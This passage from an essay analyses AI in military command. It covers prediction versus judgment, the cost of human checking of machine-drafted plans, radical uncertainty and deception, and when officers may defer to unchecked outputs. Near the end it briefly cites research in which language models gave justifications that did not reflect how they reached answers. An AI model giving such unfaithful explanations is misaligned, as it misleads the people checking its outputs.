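Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion through economics. They treat machine learning as a cheaper form of prediction. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth. In terms of Simon's textbook rule, prediction supplies the probabilities P(s|a) and judgment supplies the values V(s).

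In later work, Lindsay uses an umbrella to explain the difference. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet compared with carrying one. If the chance of rain is 30%, someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take it, because 0.3 × 5 is more than 1. With the same forecast, someone who minds getting wet only twice as much should leave it at home, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 1.

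Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for judgment to rise as AI makes prediction easier, because someone has to decide whether each additional prediction is worth acting on. Good data also becomes more valuable, since the predictions fail without it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay traced the pattern through military history in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Mechanisation first helped armies move and fire, and digital networks then helped them collect and share data. Each change put pressure on another part of the decision. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces do more but required more complex command. Sensors then produced more data than analysts could interpret, a problem that AI now eases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more human effort to go into guiding the software.

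They sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

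Judgment can also move up or down the hierarchy. If a commander can say in advance what should follow from each prediction, one decision covers many cases and authority becomes more centralized. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to a diagnosis with one clear treatment, which leaves the doctor little to decide. Diabetes and depression need different treatment in different patients, so a doctor has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to present many cases that need this kind of individual judgment, and junior personnel would have to handle more of them.

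None of this guarantees better decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate" in a passage from the 2022 article reprinted by the website OODA Loop. Their theory only partly supports the idea that the limit moves away from gathering information, because data is one of the two things that become more valuable. For example, an air planner who has to phone a squadron to learn which pilots have qualified on a missile lacks data that better interpretation would not supply.

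In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) analysed a formal model in which judgment takes effort because someone has to think through the payoff in each possible situation. In this model, prediction and judgment are complements, like bread and butter, only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". Suppose software can tell apart 1,000 enemy dispositions, but a staff has had time to work out its best response to only 20. Distinguishing the rest more accurately then helps the staff little. Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment in war notoriously difficult, so better prediction may add less there than the comparison with bread and butter suggests. In the worst case, a headquarters would resemble the targeting cell that went from 20 nominations an hour to 60 and still made 15 sound decisions.

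### The institutions that AI needs

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that businesses can supply the data and judgment that AI needs because institutions support them, meaning shared standards, stable rules and accepted ways of settling disputes. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because maps follow common standards and records of past trips are plentiful, though the driver still has to cope with crowded streets. In war, opponents deceive each other and break rules, while governments, military services and allies disagree about what they are fighting for.

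Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear goals, no need for a detailed explanation and a task that changes slowly. Lindsay finds only one condition easier to meet in war, a tolerance for error, and he notes that a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation may tolerate much less error. He also finds the hope that AI will make war faster ironic, because faster change would undermine one of the conditions under which AI works.

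Part of the list is dated, because one condition excludes tasks that need long chains of reasoning and wide background knowledge, which current language models handle far better than the models of 2017 did. Other conditions depend less on what the models can do. For instance, a commander who must answer to a court martial for a decision still needs to explain it.

Armed forces nevertheless use AI. Lindsay attributes this to doctrine, reporting formats and standard procedures, which turn parts of war into repeatable tasks that AI handles better. He expects the best results in areas like logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis. His view agrees with the case for automating air mission scheduling.

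These institutions require continuous work by people, who have to decide what the software should predict and when, and repair it. Lindsay recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on American missile defence in the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that helicopters took programmers to Navy ships to modify software. The engineers who retrained Maven's models overnight during the war in Ukraine were doing similar work. Counting only the officers who read an AI system's output therefore understates how many people its use requires.

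Lindsay argues that the new limit lies partly in the organisation. As software connects more units, agencies and allies, someone has to reconcile their different priorities. He warns that this could create more administrative complexity than anyone can manage.

### Where prediction and judgment run together

Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour needs a point where the machine's work stops and a person's begins. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in an essay for CSIS that this boundary will blur into a continuum. Militaries could try to preserve it through recruitment, wargames and training, but Johnson expects cognitive bias, politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia and the pressure to move before a rival to undermine those efforts.

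Whoever set the rule for ranking Maven's targets by strategic importance decided how much a missile battery matters compared with a communications node, though the resulting list looks like a prediction. Whoever set the detection threshold also chose between two kinds of error. If the software reports a possible launcher only when its confidence exceeds 90%, it will miss launchers that a 60% threshold would have caught, but it will raise fewer false alarms. An officer who reads the finished list may not know that anyone made either choice.

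Johnson's other reason is that small tactical decisions can have strategic effects, so it is unclear whose judgment should apply. Junior leaders would have to judge in real time whether machine outputs are reliable and ethical. Senior commanders would see the same data and be tempted to intervene from afar. Young officers might then get too little practice at making difficult decisions, and they would need that practice if an enemy cut their communications.

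Prediction and judgment remain distinct despite this objection. The chance of rain and a person's dislike of getting wet are different things, even if one program contains both. But Johnson gives reason to doubt that an army can assign prediction to software and reserve judgment for its officers. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for judgments that people specify in advance, but a value hidden in a threshold may be one that no commander knowingly approved. Some of the limit would then move past the staff to the people who develop and configure the system. Officers could not ease that part of the limit by interpreting more carefully, because they would not see the values built into the system.

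Johnson also makes the stronger claim that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment for command decisions. The DASH-3 experiment is evidence that AI can complement people in tactical planning, at least in a simulation, but it did not test strategic understanding.

### What checking does to a 400-fold gain

The DASH-2 figures can be used to estimate how much a limit on checking matters. Human staffs took 5.3 minutes per plan and the software took 0.8 seconds, which is the source of the 400-fold gain. But some of the software's plans were flawed, and Major General Claude told Breaking Defense that for the foreseeable future people would have to make sure the plans were viable.

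If checking a machine plan takes *c* minutes, a checked plan takes *c* minutes plus the 0.013 minutes of drafting. The gain over the human rate is then

gain = 5.33 / (0.013 + *c*).

| Time to check one machine plan | Output of checked plans, compared with the human rate |
|---|---|
| No check | 400 times |
| 10 seconds | 30 times |
| 1 minute | 5.3 times |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 5.3 minutes | The same |
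| 10 minutes | About half |

A two-minute check removes almost all of the 400-fold gain. Even with instant drafting, the gain would be only about 2.7-fold. Cutting the check to one minute would double the output.

The two-minute checking time is an assumption. The Air Force collected data on operators' workload during DASH-2, but its published results do not include checking times. The calculation assumes that one crew does all the work, handles one plan at a time, checks every machine plan and catches every error. It also assumes that human plans need no separate check, because people test whether their plans will work while drafting them.

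That last assumption favours the humans. If their plans also need a two-minute check, each takes 7.3 minutes and the software's advantage rises to 3.6-fold. If both kinds of plan take equally long to check, the software is always faster, though its relative advantage shrinks as checks get longer. The gain disappears only if a machine plan takes 5.3 minutes longer to check than a human one. Machine plans might take somewhat longer to check, because the checker did not write them and has to work out why each weapon was paired with its target. Claude blamed the errors partly on developers having only two weeks to build the tools, so a finished product might need less checking.

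A commander who needs only one sound plan per problem has far fewer plans to check than one who wants them all checked. One company's software generated 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, and checking them all at two minutes each would take 200 hours. If 70% were valid, the figure the Air Force gave for one case, a checker would find a sound plan after 1.4 attempts on average. One person could then find a sound plan for each of the 20 problems in about 57 minutes.

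This shorter estimate assumes that errors in one plan are independent of errors in the others. If a whole batch shared a fault, the search would take longer. Even so, a headquarters that wants the best of 300 plans has much more checking to do than one that wants a workable plan soon.

### When a shifted limit is still an improvement

Supporters of AI can accept that the limit has moved and reply that a headquarters producing 2.6 times as many checked plans is still better off, because its total capacity has risen. The benefit is even clearer with cockpit warnings. A crew has to interpret a warning whenever it arrives, and has more time to do so if it arrives after two seconds rather than 20 minutes.

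The reply is stronger when the software also improves quality. In DASH-3, the human staff took 19 minutes per plan, and 48% of their plans were viable. If they also spent two minutes checking each plan, they would produce a viable, checked plan about every 44 minutes. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the software took under a minute, but also that it was up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes. With the same two-minute check, the best tool would produce a viable plan every three to four minutes on these figures, or 11 to 14 times the human rate. The advantage over a practised staff would probably be smaller, but it would have to shrink a great deal before the shift stopped being worthwhile.

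A shifted limit can therefore leave a headquarters much better off, but it is less certain that everyone gains. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect future low-ranking soldiers to need both a commander's feel for a confused battle and the skill to reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arise. An army that gives them this work without the training has moved the limit to people poorly placed to deal with it. People near the targets may also be worse off. If a headquarters uses its new capacity to approve 50% more strikes, and the share of mistaken strikes stays the same, mistaken strikes also rise by 50%.

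The gain may also shrink over time. Brennan writes that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations, and much of that knowledge comes from having done the work by hand. Pfaff warns that people who delegate more of their thinking may lose their understanding of how the software reaches its conclusions, and so lose the ability to notice when an output does not fit the situation. Officers who drafted plans for years before the software arrived might check one in two minutes. If their successors need four, the gain falls from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold. If they check just as quickly but notice less, the plans will get worse without any drop in the number produced.

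## The case that war sets limits no analysis can lift

A third view places the limit in war itself, whereas the first two place it inside the headquarters, either in its capacity to process information or in the people who interpret the results. Enemies deceive and adapt, some events have no precedent, and someone has to choose between conflicting aims. Most of the bounds on Simon's list are limits of the decision-maker, but on this view a commander with unlimited time, attention and computing power would still face most of the uncertainty that matters. That would be true however an army redistributes cognition (in Pfaff's term) between people and machines.

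The political scientist Janice Gross Stein thinks researchers often overlook limits of this kind. In *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, Stein (2024) recounts how psychologists attributed poor threat estimates to biases in the people who made them. They developed this explanation in laboratories, and Stein considers it a category error that others then applied it to international crises in which nobody could have calculated the odds. A leader who fails to foresee an attack may have reasoned well in a situation that allowed no good forecast.

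### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries comes from intelligence work. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, explains it in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to solve such puzzles. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes an example from the writer Malcolm Gladwell: satellites could not have shown in advance what would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

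Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) makes a similar distinction between resolvable and radical uncertainty. People can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or describe it with known probabilities, as in roulette. Under radical uncertainty, they often don't even know what kinds of things might happen. According to Roblog's *Clash of mindsets* (2020), Kay and King recognise a puzzle by asking whether people more or less understand the underlying process, whether it stays constant over time, and whether it is independent of what they do and believe. The Soviet missile count comes close to passing all three tests, while Iraq's future failed them all, since it depended partly on what the occupiers did.

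Many military decisions involve both puzzles and mysteries. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from Kay and King's book, describes a 2011 meeting at which President Obama considered raiding a compound in Pakistan. His advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was there ranged from 30% to 95%. Obama later called these "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Bin Laden's location was still a puzzle, because he was either in the compound or not. How Pakistan would respond to the raid was closer to a mystery.

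Rough numbers can still help. Suppose that finding bin Laden does three units of good and raiding the wrong house does two units of harm. The raid is then worthwhile if the chance of finding him is above 40%. Advisers who put the chance at 80% and 95% would both favor the raid, while one who puts it at 30% would oppose it. Kay and King have good reason to distrust the precision of such figures. But a president who rejects them still has to decide whether to raid, and given those values, the decision implies a belief about whether the chance is above 40%.

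### An enemy who reacts

Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts military decisions into three environments. Under certainty, as in calculating a shell's path, the outcome follows from the inputs. Under risk, as in predicting when an engine part will fail, past records supply the probabilities. Under uncertainty, nobody reliably knows the outcomes or their probabilities, and enemies create this condition on purpose. If they know that software uses vehicle movements to predict offensives, they can move vehicles to suggest an attack that isn't coming.

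Better sensors may not solve this problem. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or the south. Vehicles gather in the north before 90% of northern attacks and 10% of southern ones, so when they gather there, the chance of a northern attack is 90%. The enemy then learns it is being watched and places decoys, so that vehicles also appear in the north before 90% of southern attacks. The same sighting now leaves the chance at 50%, where it was before the sighting, even though the sensor works as well as ever. Software that kept the old figures and treated three sightings of the same decoys as independent would put the chance of a northern attack at 99.9%.

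Designers can allow for deception in a model. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review from August 2026, treats false enemy positions as one form of partial observability, meaning that the decision-maker sees only part of the true situation. But designers need some estimate of how often the enemy will use decoys, and the enemy can change that at will.

Game theory shows how firm this limit can be. Suppose a defender has one reserve force and must send it north or south before the attack. If the defender follows a fixed rule, an enemy who discovers it will attack on the other side. A defender who decides by coin toss will be in the right place half the time. If the enemy also tosses a coin and keeps the result secret, no amount of computing power can improve those odds, though a second reserve or a well-placed spy would help.

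Real enemies are less disciplined than this. They have habits and a limited supply of decoys, and software that detected a habit could beat 50% until they changed it. Whether a particular tank is a decoy is also a puzzle, which a heat sensor might solve. AI can therefore loosen the limit that deception sets, but only until the enemy adapts.

### Orientation and genius

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, builds a broader argument from two military thinkers. The first is John Boyd, who devised the observe-orient-decide-act loop. Johnson thinks the most important part of the loop is orientation, in which people make sense of what they observe, though many officers treat the loop as a case for speed. Boyd thought culture, experience and unfolding circumstances form a person's orientation, which shapes what the person notices, decides and does. If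 a staff misunderstands what the enemy wants, observing faster may only lead it to the wrong decision sooner.

The second is Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general and theorist. He wrote that war directs force against an opponent who reacts, so nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. Commanders therefore need what he called genius, which includes the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Johnson argues that machine learning cannot supply this genius. These systems infer from past cases, and their predictions get worse when there are few cases or someone has tampered with the cases. For a war between nuclear powers, they would have to learn from simulations. Johnson argues that people can reason to the best explanation of something new and examine their own thinking.

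A better model would not fix the lack of data on nuclear war. It might reason more carefully from general principles, but nobody could check its forecasts against a record of such wars. Human commanders have no experience of nuclear war either.

Johnson's claim that people cope better with novelty needs separate evidence, and the historical support is only mixed. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, illustrates the unpredictability of war with Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion in 2022. Both surprised experienced officers who had the kind of judgment Johnson describes, though the German and Ukrainian commanders also used human judgment successfully. These cases show that war is hard to predict, but not whether the surprised staffs would have done better or worse with AI.

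Johnson's description of the software as static and isolated from its surroundings is also out of date. Maven now takes in new data continuously, and engineers can retrain its models overnight.

### What models can reason about

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further than Johnson. They argue that command requires abductive logic, that machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that more data or computing power cannot turn one into the other. Induction generalises from cases, so if armoured columns with fuel trucks have usually attacked, the next such column probably will too. Abduction looks for an explanation, such as that the enemy parked the trucks in the open to be seen. In May 2026, Ogîgău-Neamțiu made the related claim that AI cannot understand tactics as means to an end and may force new behaviour into old categories.

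This is a fair description of an image classifier, which has to assign what it sees to one of its categories, but a poor one of the best models of late 2026, which solve mathematical problems that no one had solved and can work out why a large program fails. Denzel's planners, discussed below, also had language models propose competing explanations of what their command was for. Ogîgău-Neamțiu reports that even an older program, trained by trial and error, beat human F-16 pilots in simulated combat, using tactics the pilots had not thought of. How a model learned is therefore a weak guide to what it can do.

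Proofs and simulated dogfights have clear results. Roblog's example of a puzzle is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians 358 years to prove. Recent progress refutes the general claim that models cannot reason about new problems, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge an enemy's intentions. A staff may never learn whether it read those intentions correctly, so this skill is hard to measure in people as well as in machines.

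Johnson limited his argument to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks. He wrote that a general AI could complete Boyd's whole loop alone and outwit any human adversary. If a machine could do that, some of the limits on commanders today would come from the commanders themselves and not from war. An article in War on the Rocks raises the concern that advanced AI may devise brilliant strategies that commanders cannot understand, which is the opposite of Hunter and Bowen's concern. The limit would then be human interpretation, as the second view holds.

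Some criticisms of AI planning concern only particular products. Military Strategy Magazine describes an experiment at the US Army War College in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason about geography or retain information over long periods. Developers can address the first two faults by connecting a model to a calculator and mapping software. These faults may be serious for a staff using the product, but they are not limits set by war.

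### Aims that someone has to choose

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, has used language models in campaign planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026), he argues that operational art, the design of campaigns that connect individual battles to the purpose of a war, needs causal reasoning under uncertainty. Planners need a theory of why one action should lead to another, and they cannot prove it beforehand. They also have to decide which objective comes first when they cannot achieve all of them. Denzel writes that priority is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority".

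His team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven, along with models on another platform, to define the command's roles and missions. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. Drafts took so little effort to produce that the team could try several and see where each failed. Each draft was coherent, but it usually failed because it made one role subordinate to another. The planners concluded that no single description would fit and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

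This is one participant's account, and a team without the software might have reached the same conclusion more slowly. Denzel's two claims also need different tests. Whether models can reason well about causes depends on the model, and current ones can at least propose and criticise causal theories. The other claim, that nobody can prove such a theory in advance, applies equally to theories that officers write.

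His claim about priorities does not depend on model quality. Software can already rank objectives, and so can a junior officer, but neither has the authority to commit a country to the result. Analysis can still show how the choice of priorities affects which plan is better. Suppose plan A scores 8 for protecting bases and 3 for keeping allies' support, while plan B scores 4 and 7. Plan A is better if protecting bases gets more than half the weight. Software can calculate that threshold, but the commander has to decide how much weight protecting bases should get.

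### The body count in Vietnam

The best-known case of military measurement gone wrong is the American count of enemy dead in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, brought methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. Captured territory meant little in this war, so the body count came to seem a better measure of progress. Gallitelli describes two failures. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the figures could not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to continue. Modern software might have corrected some of the exaggeration by comparing reports with imagery, but a more accurate count still would not have measured that determination.

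Popular accounts exaggerate how much the Americans relied on this number. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2011) disputes the belief that it was the army's only measure of progress. According to a War on the Rocks article based largely on the book, the American command collected more than 180 metrics, none of which captured the war's complexity. The command therefore did not lack data. The worst distortions came from units in the field, where the count created bad incentives. Crane's (2012) review of the book, also titled *No Sure Victory*, endorses Daddis's argument that the Americans mistook effort for progress under this system. A count of targets struck, such as the White House's figure of 13,000 in Iran, also measures effort and cannot show whether the strikes advanced the war's political aims.

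Many officers came to distrust the body count. General Douglas Kinnard sent an anonymous questionnaire to generals who had served in Vietnam, and 64% completed it, according to War Room (2026), an Army War College publication. Gallitelli reports that only 2% considered the count an effective measure of success. This suggests that people can recognise a bad measure that their organisation keeps using. But the generals answered in 1974, with hindsight, so the survey does not show how many had seen the problem in time to act on it.

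Measurement is still useful in war. Gallitelli also cites Christopher Lawrence's study of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which found force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates useful for explaining who won. Hundreds of battles have recorded outcomes that analysts can compare, but there is no similar record of an enemy population's willingness to keep fighting.

### A commander with AI and one without

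The same mysteries limit human commanders and machines, so a limit that AI cannot remove is not in itself a reason to do without AI. The fair comparison is between a commander who has the software and one who doesn't. Suppose a staff anticipates the enemy's next move 40% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI. Most of its forecasts would still be wrong, but the software would have helped. The published DASH results do not show how well people or software anticipate an enemy who adapts.

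AI could also help without improving the forecast. Stein recommends that leaders who face radical uncertainty treat their first response as provisional, watch what happens and adjust. If software shows after one day instead of three that the enemy is not reacting as expected, the commander can abandon a failing plan two days sooner. This works for a patrol route or a supply plan but is much less useful for a decision to start a war, which a leader cannot easily reverse.

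The importance of the third view also depends on how often war's own limits are the main constraint on a decision. Ogîgău-Neamțiu writes that uncertainty dominates military operations, but much staff work consists of puzzles, such as which pilots have qualified on a missile. A headquarters that is slow at this work can gain from AI long before the enemy's intentions become its main problem. More analysis adds little for a headquarters that already has good data and well-tested plans and is waiting to see whether an ally will stay in the war. The third view is therefore more convincing about campaign design and the decision to go to war than about scheduling aircraft.

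### Confident answers to open questions

Where war itself limits rational decisions, AI does not remove the limits. At most it loosens some for a time, as with deception, and it can make them harder to see. Suppose a screen shows an 82% chance that an object is a truck and an 82% chance that an enemy brigade will withdraw. Engineers can test the first figure by taking thousands of images for which the software gave an 82% chance of a truck and checking whether about 82% of them show one. There may be no comparable set of past cases for testing the second. The two numbers look equally reliable, so an officer who has learned to trust the first may also trust the second.

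Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, traces this problem to the military ideal of complete, real-time awareness. She criticizes this ideal for treating ambiguity on the ground as noise around a clear signal. If villagers' loyalties are divided, for example, that ambiguity is a fact about the village, and a system that labels each person friendly or hostile hides it from the commander.

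Plans can hide uncertainty in the same way. Denzel expects the most dangerous failures of AI planning to look orderly, with coherent plans and defensible assumptions. He has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He wants staffs to show commanders several framings of a problem and where each one fails, so that commanders can see what is left to decide.

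## When it is reasonable to accept a machine output unchecked

A headquarters that receives outputs faster than its officers can verify them can act on some unchecked, discard some, or leave some waiting while the situation changes. Each choice can lead to deaths, so never acting on an unchecked output is not automatically safe. To choose well, an officer has to know how often the system is wrong on this kind of case, how common the target is, how old the data are, and what is missing from them.

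### What an alert means

Suppose software searches for missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. That produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so only 32% of the 293 alerts are right. One analyst who spends a minute on each alert would need almost five hours to check them all.

A vendor could truthfully call this software 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%. To decide whether to believe an alert, an officer needs to know what share of alerts are right, and that depends heavily on how common launchers are:

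| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The software is equally good in every row, but a unit that learned to trust it while watching a missile base would trust it far too much when watching a busy motorway.

The error rates can also change with the terrain, as they did for Maven between Afghanistan and the Philippines. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that operators don't always notice such changes. If new terrain raised the launcher software's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the share of its alerts that were correct would fall from 32% to 19%.

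The age of an identification matters because launchers move. If one in ten drives off each hour, a correct identification from six hours ago has a 53% chance of still giving the right location. Buildings don't move, but their use can change, and out-of-date data are central to accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Gaps in the data are harder to spot. Probasco and colleagues note that units with poor communications may not report their positions, and that some opponents hide better than others. A valley that looks empty on the map may be one that nobody has searched. Wood and Rebera (2026) describe a different kind of gap in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Targeting software may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss something that would make a person hesitate to attack, such as the fact that the soldier is bathing.

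The software's own explanations may not fill these gaps, so verifying an output requires evidence from another source. Probasco and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which language models produced justifications that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. They also cite research showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

### When a check is worth its cost

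Whether to look for that evidence depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of the time a check takes, in the same units as *L*. An officer who accepts the output unchecked expects to lose *q* × *L*. An officer who checks pays *c*, and still suffers the loss if the output is wrong and the check misses it. Checking is therefore better when

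*c* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *q* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

An alert from the launcher software has a 68% chance of being false (*q*). If a one-minute check catches nine in ten false alerts, it is worthwhile whenever acting on a false alert would be worse than losing 1.6 minutes of the analyst's time. Firing a missile at a lorry is far worse than that, so someone should check every alert before anyone fires.

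Of the 9,707 vehicles that the software did not flag, five are launchers, so *q* is about 0.05%. Checking all 9,707 would take 162 hours and find four or five launchers, or about 36 hours for each one found. Most headquarters would sensibly leave these vehicles unchecked, but 36 hours would be worth spending if one missed launcher could destroy a city.

This rule compares checking an output only with accepting it. If no check is possible, *d* is zero and checking is never worthwhile, but that does not make the output safe to act on. An officer who must either act on an unchecked launcher alert or ignore it should act only if the benefit of hitting a real launcher is at least 2.1 times the harm of a mistaken strike. The rule also assumes that a check never rejects a correct output.

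Time pressure raises *c*, because each minute has more urgent uses. Suppose an output has a 2% chance of error, an error does as much harm as losing 100 ordinary minutes of staff work, and a 30-second check would reveal half of all errors. The check prevents an average loss of one minute, so the staff should do it on a quiet night. During a missile attack, each minute might be worth four ordinary ones. The check then uses the equivalent of two ordinary minutes, and the staff should accept the output unchecked. More reliable software also weakens the case for checking, because it lowers *q*. At an error rate of 0.5%, the check prevents an average loss of only 15 seconds, so the staff should skip it even on a quiet night.

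It can be reasonable to accept each output unchecked even though the errors add up. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 accepted outputs will contain 20 errors on average. An officer who has accepted 35 outputs is more likely than not to have accepted at least one error.

The officer may still have chosen well despite the total harm from errors, because the time saved adds up too. During the missile attack, checking all 1,000 outputs would use the equivalent of 2,000 minutes and prevent ten errors whose combined harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes. The calculation changes if the harm from errors grows faster than their number. For example, an alliance might survive one mistaken strike but not twenty. An officer who handles one output at a time won't see this effect, so whoever approves the procedure has to consider the total harm.

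An organisation partly chooses the values of *c* and *L*. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. By that account, people supervised the software closely before October 2023, but policy then changed. "We didn't go through them one by one," a source said of the targets. An organisation can stop checking without any improvement in the software, because it values time more or minds mistakes less.

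### Deference as a form of satisficing

Rearranging the rule gives an acceptable error rate, *c* / (*d* × *L*). An officer accepts outputs whose chance of error is below this rate and checks the others. In the example above, the acceptable rate is 1% on the quiet night and 4% during the attack. In experiments, people often rely on machines more or less than the machines' accuracy warrants, and the rule gives a standard for judging their reliance.

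This is a new form of satisficing, in which the acceptable error rate serves as Simon's aspiration level. Commanders have long applied a similar standard to information. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's 40/70 rule, under which a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide but should not wait for more than 70%, because the decision may then come too late.

Simon's chess player could look at a position and see that it was won. An officer who defers to software judges whether the system is good enough, without examining the option it produces. This saves even more effort, but if the officer is wrong about the system's error rate, the mistake affects every output the officer accepts.

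Wood and Rebera give a reason to include more than time in *c*. They treat judgment as a finite resource that runs down with fatigue, overload and stress and recovers with rest. A veteran may need little of it for a decision that would exhaust a novice. They imagine a commander whose opponent is mobilising but has not yet attacked. She can manage the present threat, but would be overwhelmed if the enemy also opened a second front or began sabotage behind her lines. Her colleagues have no time to spare, and simpler software cannot reduce her workload enough.

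Wood and Rebera think she may then hand some tasks to opaque systems, where nobody can follow how the input leads to the output. She could let them analyse surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset conditions occur, or run the whole targeting cycle, but only against incoming missiles and drones. She should not use an opaque system that offers no clear benefit.

Nobody can measure how much judgment a person has left, so the commander has to assess herself. Wood and Rebera also advise tired users to wait until they have recovered, if they can, before using opaque systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with turning to such a system because one is about to be overwhelmed. The commander can follow both pieces of advice by deciding while rested which outputs she will accept and under what conditions.

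### The philosophical case for deferring

The rule assumes that it is permissible to accept an answer one does not understand. Wood and colleagues cite *Deference to Opaque Systems and Morally Exemplary Decisions* (Fritz, 2024) as a general argument that people should defer to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Such an argument has to show that an officer can act well, and not just get the right result, without knowing how the system reached its answer.

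Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out an argument for deference based on track records. If a source is reliably more accurate than a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers and setting their own reasons aside. Combining those reasons with the source's answers risks making the result less accurate.

Suppose that software and an officer each judge whether vehicles are launchers. The software is right 95% of the time and the officer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 23% of the vehicles, and the software is right in 83% of those disagreements. An officer who always defers to the software is right 95% of the time, but one who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements is right only 87.5% of the time.

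But an officer who always defers to the software follows it in the 4% of cases where it is wrong and the officer's own judgement is right. An officer who could recognise those cases, and overruled the software only in them, would be right 99% of the time.

Lange therefore rejects complete deference. He argues that people should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

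- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system, as when software tested in a desert has to search a jungle.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as repeated confusion of fuel trucks with launchers.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The officer has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider, such as a phone call from an aid agency about its convoy.

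Lange developed these conditions for expert work in general, and the military examples are only illustrations. The conditions fit Fritz's general position that deference can be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Looking for these warning signs should take less time than verifying an output, especially if someone has already listed the system's known faults. It also gives the officer a reason to keep learning about the subject, which Lange thinks protects against losing expertise.

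Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for having their outputs accepted unchecked. Some medical imaging tools come close, because they do one narrow job, have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results. A targeting model used in a new theatre against an enemy who adapts is further from that standard.

### Errors that come together

The case for deferring to a system weakens if its errors tend to occur together. If errors are independent, a headquarters that accepts 1,000 outputs a day from a system with a 2% error rate will accept more than 30 wrong ones on only about one day in a hundred. Another system with the same average error rate might always be right except on one day in fifty, when snow or a new type of decoy makes all 1,000 outputs wrong. Twenty analysts working separately would be unlikely to fail so completely, because they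 would not all make the same mistake.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic changed people's habits. People and computers can also make the same errors when they share data. If a single sensor supplies most of the reports from an area, both may give it too much weight, and ten reports that agree may amount to one piece of evidence. An enemy also has good reason to look for conditions in which the software always fails.

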